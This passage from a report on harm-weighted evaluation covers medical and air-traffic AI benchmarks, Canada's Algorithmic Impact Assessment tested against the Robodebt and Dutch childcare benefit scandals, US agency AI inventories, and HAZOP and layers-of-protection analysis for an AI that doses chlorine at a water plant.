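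For comparison, the team scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every model did better. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so the raters judged no omission severe in the other 63 percent of cases. The worst model could have caused severe harm in 24.6 percent of all cases, so it probably left out something vital in more than half of the 37 percent where a severe omission was possible.

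Omissions can also depend heavily on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test, scores omission harm from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several time-critical scenarios but 4 on a harm-reduction scenario where four of the other five models scored 1.

A single overall score can hide differences in severe errors even when it accounts for severity. In the first version of NOHARM, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same overall score, 58.3 and 58.2 percent, according to ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. But PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Gemini, a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing between them.

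Doximity, which sells a clinical AI tool, says its product beat later models on the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and ranked first for safety. Its competitor AMBOSS also claims to lead the field. Neither claim should carry much weight, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools they tested.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a different test with 900 diagnostic cases, includes even newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, was too small to show that it was better. AI models, including some in the ranking, wrote the reference answers, which clinicians have not finished checking.

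### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The team graded the plans the same way as the models' answers, using a score that combines how much of the advice was appropriate with how much of the appropriate care it covered, both weighted by severity.

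Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without, but below the best models working alone. They made little use of the assistant, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case when they used it, and often left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's.

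This is good evidence that the assistant improved the written plans, but weaker evidence that the models are better doctors. The grader is strict and often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing down. But the physicians and the models had nearly the same instructions to be complete, so brevity probably does not explain the whole gap.

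### Scoring air traffic control instructions

In air traffic control, a single wrong number can put two aircraft on the same runway. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models extract the parts of an instruction that matter most. The team, led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, presented the work that October at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. The paper's first task uses 500 transcribed exchanges from American and European air traffic, which five controllers labelled by hand.

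Each part of an instruction has a weight, based on a survey of 40 controllers who rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand that part. The aircraft's callsign, the runway and the altitude each have a weight of 1.0, a heading 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, a radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the control unit 0.2.

An ordinary weighted average would still let several correct details make up for a missing altitude. Chang and colleagues therefore use a weighted geometric mean:

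score = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of part i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got that part right and 0 if it did not, and ε is a tiny constant (0.00001) that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose a controller tells an Air Malta flight to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower on a given frequency. The callsign, heading, control unit and frequency have a total weight of 2.4. One missing part has this effect:

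| Missing part | Share of total weight | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.4 of 2.4 | 0.833 | 0.148 |
| Heading | 0.8 of 2.4 | 0.667 | 0.021 |

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, writes that a model can get a perfect 1.0 for meaning while misidentifying the runway. This can happen if the score covers only the type of instruction, because "hold short of runway 27" and "hold short of runway 22" are the same type. F1, the main conventional measure in the paper, also checks the details but often deducts little for the wrong runway. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the callsign from an instruction to climb, so the order was no longer addressed to any aircraft. Its F1 score was 0.889 and its geometric score was 0.01.

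GPT-5.4, the best model without special prompting, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the geometric score across the whole test. Chang and colleagues call this difference a "semantic-safety gap", but part of it arises because a geometric mean can never exceed the ordinary weighted average. Their comparison with human judgement is more convincing. Controllers rated whether 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

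The new score also only partly solves the original problem, because it requires an exact match. Models often put "turn left heading two eight zero" in one field instead of splitting it into an action and a number, and the score then counts the heading as missing. GPT-5.4 preserved the number in 86 of 93 instructions with an explicit heading, so some of the apparently dangerous errors are errors in formatting.

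### What risk-aware fine-tuning changed

Chang and colleagues also trained models with risk-aware fine-tuning, which penalises mistakes on critical details such as altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns more heavily. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every word of the target answer equally. The small open model Qwen3-8B had a geometric score of 0.109 before fine-tuning, 0.515 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.686 after risk-aware fine-tuning. The F1 score also improved. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the risk-aware model was trained on three passes through the data and the other on only two.

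In the second task, the model judges whether a pilot's readback is safe and rates the risk. A readback is the repetition of an instruction to confirm it. Of the 1,000 test readbacks, 700 contain an error, so a program that flagged every one would be right 70 percent of the time. Without special prompting or training, the models were right 71 to 79 percent of the time.

The models' risk ratings varied even more. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus did about equally well on the first task, but GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 46 percent of readbacks and Qwen-plus in 5 percent.

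After risk-aware fine-tuning, three small models correctly identified 93 to 95 percent of readbacks as safe or unsafe. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, also improved its accuracy on risk levels from 24 to 94 percent. But it rated the risk too low in 8 percent of cases, up from 3 percent, and that error is more dangerous than rating it too high.

### Harm bands and swapped ranks

Medicine and air traffic control allow experts to rate individual errors. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, instead assign a weight to each application. They test whether models treat people differently because of details such as gender, ethnicity or age, and sort nine applications into three bands:

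| Band | Weight | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment, mental health assessment |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

Mekky and colleagues rate the severity of harm by whether people can reverse it, whether it falls on vulnerable groups, and whether it is immediate or builds up over time. Recruitment is in the severe band because rejected applicants often have no recourse and the effects on a career can last. Education is in the moderate band because other teachers and later tests can correct a biased tutor. The same system can move between bands, and they would rate the translation of medical instructions as severe.

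They rate general chatbots as mild on the grounds that users generally understand the limitations and do not treat the answers as authoritative. But Wu and colleagues note that patients routinely ask language models for medical advice, which suggests that a chatbot's band should depend on how people use it.

Weighting errors by harm can change how models rank. In a hypothetical case, model A makes nine mild errors, and model B makes two mild errors and one severe one.

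| Scoring | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts 1 | 9 | 3 | B |
| Severe errors count 3 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Severe errors count 24 | 9 | 26 | A |

HALF gives severe errors a weight of 3, and NOHARM gives them a weight of 24. The models swap ranks when the severe weight exceeds 7, so someone has to decide whether one severe error is worse than seven mild ones.

In HALF's results, weighting by harm reverses the order of GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. On a plain average of the twelve datasets, GPT-4.1-mini leads by 56.6 to 55.5. With the harm weights, o4-mini leads by 58.5 to 57.9 because it does better in the severe band. Mekky and colleagues describe much larger changes, such as Claude 4 falling from an "unweighted" 76.3 to 60.7, but Claude 4's twelve scores in the same table average 60.9. Compared with the plain averages, weighting moves no model by more than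 about three points, partly because six of the twelve datasets are in the severe band, so it already makes up half of the unweighted score.

Weights also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. HALF gives triple weight to fairness in severe applications such as legal judgment, but a model can score well on fairness by performing equally badly for everyone. On legal judgment, the small model Llama 8B scores 0.78 for fairness and Claude 4 only 0.28, although Llama's F1 scores are around 25 out of 100 and Claude's are about 60.

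### Who sets the weights, and how far experts agree

NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. The team tried many combinations and chose one for which small changes in the weights hardly affected the ranking of models, rather than asking doctors how many mild errors are as bad as a severe one. This choice makes the ranking stable, but it does not show that the weights reflect harm to patients.

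Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* uses penalties that are easier to interpret. Missing a serious illness entirely has a penalty of 7, and escalating a harmless case has a penalty of 1. Taken at face value, these penalties imply that a model should escalate whenever the chance of serious illness is above one in eight. Doctors and patients can work out this threshold for themselves and disagree with it.

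Wu and colleagues report that their raters agreed on 95.5 percent of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, but they count three ratings as agreement if the ratings differ by no more than two points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one rater judged the omission mild, another moderate and the third severe. The raters evidently agreed about what a doctor should do, but the figure is much weaker evidence that they agreed about how bad it would be not to do it. Requiring severe ratings to be unanimous is a sensible precaution and probably makes the severe-error rates conservative.

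Air traffic controllers disagree too. Asked how serious it is when a pilot's readback leaves out a condition, half of the 40 controllers surveyed chose "high", 37.5 percent "critical", 7.5 percent "extreme" and 5 percent "low". Their ratings also varied with the wording of the question. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave speed an average of 2.55 when it was listed as a piece of information and 5.35 when it was listed as a type of instruction. Thirty of the controllers worked in China and none worked in America or Europe, where the test instructions came from.

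An earlier study from the same group shows how much the weights can depend on the choice of experts and setting. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) asked five controllers in Beijing about ground instructions, and their answers gave conditions a weight of 0.95. The later survey led to a weight of 0.50. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since an error in a ground instruction such as "hold short of the runway" can be fatal.

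The exact weights make little difference to the later study's results. Giving every part the same weight lowers GPT-5.4's score only from 0.541 to 0.530 and doesn't change the ranking of the models. The choice of what to require matters far more. Making conditions optional raises GPT-5.4's score to 0.713.

The constant ε should also matter, because it sets how much a single omission lowers the score. Chang and colleagues report that changing ε by several orders of magnitude leaves their scores unchanged, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. If ε were 0.001, the Air Malta example, with its missing frequency, would score 0.316 instead of 0.148.

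Expert ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing NOHARM's physicians with a jury of language models. NOHARM already uses a model to match answers to the list of actions, but people decide how bad each error is. Using models for that decision too would allow many more tests, but the models could agree with one another and still misjudge which errors matter most.

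### What the scores can justify

None of these studies measured harm to real patients or flights. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe the selected cases, not how often clinical events occur. Chang and colleagues' weights express relative importance, not the probability of an accident, and their readback test contains far more errors than its designers expect in live traffic. Of the terms in the expected-loss formula, these scores combine how often a model fails with how bad the failure could be, but leave out the chance that someone acts on the error.

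Human review reduces that chance, but less for omissions than for bad recommendations. A doctor reading a draft can reject a dangerous drug more easily than notice that a vital test is missing, because an incomplete plan can look complete. NOHARM therefore supports using a model to draft advice for a doctor who also checks for what is missing. A second model can help with this check. Wu and colleagues found that having a different model review an answer improved results by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own, although the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

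The scores do not justify letting a model advise patients without supervision. A low rate of severe errors on written cases is a reason to run a clinical trial that measures patients' health. The trial should compare the model with the care patients would otherwise get. For someone waiting months for a specialist, that care may be close to the "do nothing" option, and a model that makes some severe errors could still be an improvement.

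The case for a narrow scope is stronger in air traffic control. In Chang and colleagues' first task, even the best-performing model, with detailed prompting, got every required part right in only 61 percent of instructions, and it was working from clean transcripts. In the earlier study, adding automatic speech recognition reduced GPT-4o-mini's risk-weighted score from 0.45 to 0.07 at best. Newer models may do much better, but this would have to be shown on live audio. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) moves towards operational testing by assessing AI agents with people involved and under a regulated framework. Until a system passes that kind of test, a more suitable job would be searching recordings for possible readback errors that a controller can review later, when a missed error no longer endangers the flight.

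## Automated benefit decisions and Canada's impact scoring

The medical and air traffic tests rated individual errors. In Canada, federal officials use the Algorithmic Impact Assessment to rate a whole system before it makes decisions about real people. The rating determines which controls the system needs, and the assessment has been mandatory for new federal systems since April 2020. Benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands can be used to check the method, because official inquiries have established what went wrong in each.

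### The questionnaire and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from simple rules to neural networks. The department that wants the system fills in a questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final result. The table shows the scoring in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* as of May 2026, with examples from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

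| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the programme serve disadvantaged groups? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative if the system is down? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is the process difficult to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern benefits, debt or immigration? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects be reversed, and how long do they last? |
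| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system combine data from several sources? |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the people most affected? |
| Risk reduction | 37 | 67 | Can people challenge the decision? |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The raw impact score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Each level has its own duties, given here as they stood in the directive's April 2023 text:

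| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
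| Approval | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

The government amended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the number of peer reviewers and the rule on human decisions. It extended the notice requirement to Level I systems and required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk management in Canada.

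### How good mitigation lowers the level

The mitigation score affects the level only if it reaches 80 percent of its maximum. The tool then deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score.

Suppose a department plans a system to assess housing benefit claims, and its raw score is 88. That is 52 percent of 169, which puts the system at Level III, where a human has to make every final decision and the deputy head has to approve the launch. The officials then collect 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 percent. This deducts 13.2 points from the raw score, leaving 74.8, or about 44 percent. The system is now at Level II and can refuse a claim without a human decision. With 61 mitigation points, there would be no deduction, and a human would still have to make every final decision.

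The deduction can lower the level for any raw score between 51 and about 59 percent, and between 76 and about 88 percent. The second range covers half of Level IV. Good records and wide consultation do not make a wrongful refusal any less serious for the person refused, so the deduction mixes up severity with residual risk. There is a case for rewarding departments that invest in safeguards, and 80 percent is a demanding threshold, but the lower level can allow a department to drop the most important control.

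Another problem is that adding up the points lets reassuring answers about software make up for alarming answers about people. The 20 impact questions are worth 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to all of them gets 31 percent. Adding the maximum points for the type of decision brings it to 36 percent, which is Level II. It needs about 27 more points from the other areas to reach Level III, though most systems that can ruin people's lives would get some of those, for instance by using personal data. In air traffic control, Chang and colleagues used a geometric mean to stop good scores from making up for bad ones.

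Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that hasn't investigated a risk can therefore get a lower impact level than one that investigated it and found a problem.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. It used a fixed rule and no machine learning. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

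Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and receive A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The student's annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, the scheme calculates 13 fortnights of overpayment and a debt of A$6,500, although the student owes nothing.

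The department asked people to explain such discrepancies, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not, it used the average. People had to disprove debts for which the government had no real evidence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that some could not respond because of disability or distress. Warning flags that should have protected vulnerable people often lapsed, and private debt collectors pursued some of the debts. The Royal Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of such debts.

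From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The numbers of people differ partly because not everyone who received a debt notice paid. The later government referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

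The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled all debts based on averaging. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal action (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

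### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit to parents in advance and could reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials could not see why an application had scored high.

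The worst financial harm came from an all-or-nothing rule, not from the score, which cost no one money by itself. The rule applied to parents who had a document missing or had paid slightly too little of their share of the childcare costs. If a family received €12,000 in a year and paid €1,100 of the €1,200 it owed, the authority could reclaim the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also denied ordinary payment plans to parents they suspected of intent or gross negligence, so many of them fell deep into debt.

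The Dutch parliament's inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but more than 35,000 were later officially recognised as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

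How much of the damage the model caused is hard to determine. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies and their customers without using the model, and the all-or-nothing rule would have been just as harsh on a parent chosen at random. But because the model treated foreign nationality as a risk, it exposed some families to that rule more often than others.

### Both systems on the Canadian form

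The retrospective comparison below matches the facts of the Australian and Dutch systems to the 2025 questions but does not produce a score. Canada's directive has never applied in either country, and both systems are older than its 2020 cut-off.

| What went wrong | Closest Canadian question | Would a truthful answer reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averages misstated people's income (Australia) | Are there measures to ensure that personal information is accurate? | Yes |
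| The debts had no legal basis (Australia) | Will the project need new policy or legal authority? | Only if officials accept the legal advice |
| People had to disprove an accusation (both) | Can clients challenge the decision? | No |
| Foreign nationality raised the risk score (Netherlands) | Does the algorithm consider protected characteristics? | Yes |
| Officials did not know why a file was flagged (Netherlands) | Can the system produce reasons for its recommendations? | Yes |
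| A small shortfall cost a year's benefit (Netherlands) | How serious is the effect on people's economic interests? | Only if officials consider the rule as well as the model |

The form is good at finding discrimination. Its questions cover protected characteristics, variables that could stand in for them, and bias in the training data. A Dutch official who answered them truthfully would have had to record that nationality affected the score, and the department would have had to publish that answer.

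Canada's impact scoring is much weaker on legality. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit Australian social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet stated that no change in the law was needed. The same officials could have answered "no" to the Canadian question about new legal authority. Canadian departments also have to consult their lawyers from the start of a project, but that would not have been enough in Australia, where officials ignored the legal advice they had.

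Canada's impact scoring includes no question about who has to prove what. The closest question is about recourse, and Robodebt would have passed it because people could appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. A right of appeal also helps only people who are able to use it.

The question on reversibility could be misleading too. An official might call the effect of a debt "likely reversible" because the government can refund the money, even though it cannot undo a suicide or years of fear. The form also covers the proportion of clients the system will apply to, but not their number, even though one bad rule applied to 400,000 people is a common-cause failure on a national scale.

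Robodebt would also have received a lower impact score because its rule was easy to explain, did not learn and needed no training data. If it had reached only Level II, Canadian rules would have required an outside review but would not have required a human to make the decision. A competent reviewer would probably have spotted the averaging error within minutes. Even the human decision required at Level III would have added little for the Dutch model, because officials already reviewed the flagged files.

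### American and European alternatives

The US government uses a category instead of a score. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires extra controls for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that agencies must judge how they use the output, not the underlying technology.

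Requirements for a high-impact system include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and training for its operators. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical operations, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

A category avoids the compensation problem, because one serious effect is enough to place a system in it. But classification depends heavily on the words "principal basis". Robodebt's averages would qualify if a fixed rule counted as AI. The Dutch tax authority could have argued that its score only selected files and that an official made the decision. American agencies already make this kind of argument. For example, the Department of Homeland Security justified one classification by stating that staff could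 use the results only as investigative leads.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the duty falls on public bodies and on private users of credit and insurance scoring. They must describe the system's purpose, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and the planned response if a risk materialises. The assessment produces no score, and the Act's other rules for high-risk systems determine most of the controls.

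The original start date was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027. The Dutch model would clearly fall under the Act, which lists systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Robodebt probably would not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Canada's definition is better here, because a wrong number harms a benefit claimant just as much whether it comes from a neural network or from a division by 26.

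### Do agencies complete the assessments?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries from different years to see how agencies' answers changed. Of the 272 uses that agencies rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they classed 228 as high-impact in 2025. The other 44, about one in six, left the top category, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

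Some of those changes may have been correct, but few came with a real explanation. Of the 44 uses, 28 moved straight to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and 18 of these had none. The rest moved to a middle category that requires a justification. All 32 Justice Department entries in that category used the same sentence, which restated the category's definition. The Office of Justice Programs rated PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

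Even within the top category, 102 deployed uses (45 percent) had no answer to the question about potential impacts. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of these. Only 18 percent of the uses that had to report on operator training had an established programme. The study covers what agencies reported and not their internal work, so a blank field does not prove that nobody did an assessment, but the public cannot tell whether anyone did.

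The April deadline had some effect. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. It listed Veterans Affairs as compliant. Das and colleagues add that the department completed its answers for most uses after the deadline and moved the others into categories that did not require them. An agency can therefore comply on paper either by improving its controls or by reclassifying its uses.

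There is little evidence that assessments change plans. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security retired four AI uses, including Hurricane Score, which rated people in immigration cases. Between 2024 and 2025, the department had removed bias from the possible errors listed in its description of the tool. The description had also gone from including a process for contesting the result to saying that an appeal was "precluded by law". The new rules may have led to the retirement, but the public record doesn't show this.

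The evidence for Canada is thinner still. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the country's first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions, and found little in it about staff training, human judgement or the systems' uncertainty. One entry is a machine-learning system that identifies employment insurance cases where recalculating the benefit would change nothing. Its published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gives a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the assessment tool. That score put the system at Level I, with no peer review and no notice. Officers recalculate the benefit if a client inquires about the file, but a client who has received no notice may not know there is a reason to inquire.

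### The problem of self-scoring

In Canada, the department that wants the system also fills in the form, and it has reason to underestimate the harm because a lower level means less delay and fewer approvals. Many questions require judgement, such as whether an effect on dignity is "moderate" or "high", and a single answer can change the level when the score is near a threshold. At the design stage, many mitigation questions also begin with "Will you", so a department can earn points for measures it has only promised. The reclassifications in the United States show that the worry about self-assessment is realistic, even if they don't prove bad faith.

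Defenders of self-scoring can reply that the department knows its system best, and that hiring outside assessors for every small project would be slow and expensive. Self-scoring also has checks. The department must complete the form again before launch, when the measures it promised must be in place, and be ready to provide evidence for its answers. It must publish the result under the name of a responsible official. Outside experts review every system at Level II and above, and the Treasury Board approves those at Level IV.

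This protects well against careless mistakes but less well against a department determined to go ahead. Peer review starts only at Level II, so it cannot catch a system that its department has wrongly placed at Level I. Publication helps only if someone can act on what is published. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years.

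Some fixes would be easy. Unknown answers could get the highest score instead of the lowest, and a single "very high" impact could be enough for Level III, whatever the total score. An outside body could confirm the level of any system that refuses benefits or raises debts, and departments could still score the rest themselves. Under the 2024 draft of the directive, departments must already record complaints and human overrides and correct problems they find, but they decide whether there is a problem. A stronger rule would require departments to suspend a system once tribunals had overturned a set number of its decisions for the same reason. Such a rule might have stopped Robodebt years earlier, regardless of how officials had filled in the form.

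## AI in power plants, water systems and other hazardous installations

Canada's questionnaire gives a whole system one score, but engineers at refineries, chemical plants and waterworks assess a plant section by section. They list what could go wrong in each section, then estimate how often all the safeguards would fail at once. Both steps also work for AI. The running example is an imaginary AI system that sets the chlorine dose at a drinking water treatment plant.

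### Listing the deviations

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, operators and engineers meet to examine a plant one section at a time. They write down what each section should do and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Applying "more" to pressure, for example, means asking what could raise the pressure, what would happen if it rose and which safeguards would stop it. If the safeguards look too weak, someone on the team has to improve them.

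At the water plant, the AI reads the flow and quality of the water and sets the speed of a pump that adds sodium hypochlorite, a liquid form of chlorine. A HAZOP of that pump might begin like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The AI stops the pump | The chlorine sensor sticks at a high reading | Germs survive and reach people's homes |
| More | The dose is too high | A dirty sensor reads low | The water injures people who drink it |
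| Less | The dose is too low | Flood water is dirtier than anything in the training data | Some germs survive |
| Late | The dose rises after the flow does | The connection to a remote server is slow | A batch of poorly treated water leaves the plant |
| Other than | The AI doses the wrong chemical | Someone has mislabelled two pumps | Untreated water leaves the plant and may corrode pipes |

Unlike FMEA, a HAZOP starts from a departure from the plan, so the team can list an overdose without knowing why a neural network would cause one. This is an advantage when analysing learned components, but the team finds only what its members can imagine.

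*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses new guide words for AI alongside the traditional ones. A water company might add "unfamiliar", for inputs unlike the training data, or "invented", for made-up sensor readings that a language model uses to justify a dose.

The team also has to examine the safeguards, because these can create new hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft's fire suppression system, which is added to control one hazard but can fail in new ways. At the water plant, a device that stops the pump during an overdose turns "more" into "no", leaving the water untreated. The plant therefore also needs a way to hold back untreated water, such as an outlet valve and a tank with enough clean water for a few hours.

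### Layers of protection

An event tree shows how often a deviation would get past the safeguards. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the AI orders a dangerous overdose once every ten years, and three safeguards could stop it:

- An alarm with its own sensor alerts the control room, which stops the pump. It misses one overdose in ten.
- An operator tests a water sample by hand and also misses one in ten.
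- An interlock, a simple device that cuts power to the pump above a fixed chlorine level, fails one time in a hundred.

| What happens | Times per year | On average, once every |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm catches the overdose | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 11 years |
| The alarm misses it and the operator catches it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 111 years |
| Both miss it and the interlock stops the pump | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 1,010 years |
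| Everything fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

Process engineers use a simplified version of this calculation called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). HSE's *LOPA*, a course description from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says the method estimates how likely a scenario is with the existing safeguards and identifies any shortfall. Slides from the regulator's laboratory, HSL (2016), describe the result as a frequency that engineers compare with a target. If the target were one accident in 10,000 years, this plant would pass easily.

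The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the company saves money by connecting the alarm to the AI's own estimate of the chlorine level, and the operator starts checking the AI's dashboard instead of testing samples. When the AI is wrong, both rely on the same wrong number, and both miss the overdose half the time. The accident rate becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident every 2,000 years. That is fifty times the rate with independent layers and fails the target, although the plant still nominally has three safeguards.

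Correlation explains only part of the increase. If the alarm and the operator each still missed one overdose in ten, but both missed the same ones, the rate of undetected overdoses would rise tenfold. It rises a further fivefold because each check relies on the AI and so misses more overdoses.

Near misses could reveal the problem early. The interlock should have to stop an overdose about once in 1,000 years if the layers are independent, but about once in 20 years with the shared dashboard. If it has to stop one in the plant's third year, managers should suspect that the other two checks are no longer independent, even though the interlock worked.

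Sharing a sensor can be even worse. Suppose the AI, the alarm and the interlock all use one chlorine sensor, and a falsely low reading from it causes one overdose in five. The AI correctly responds to the reading by adding chlorine, and neither the alarm nor the interlock detects the overdose. Only the operator's hand test can still catch it, so these sensor faults alone cause 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years. A better AI model would not help, because it would also add chlorine in response to that reading.

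Under IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, the control system and the safety system should not share a device whose failure could both create a danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes this rule.

In December 2005, a petrol tank at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate layer of protection, a switch that should have stopped the flow, did not work. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the investigators recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling and a systematic assessment using methods that the industry had agreed on.

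### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

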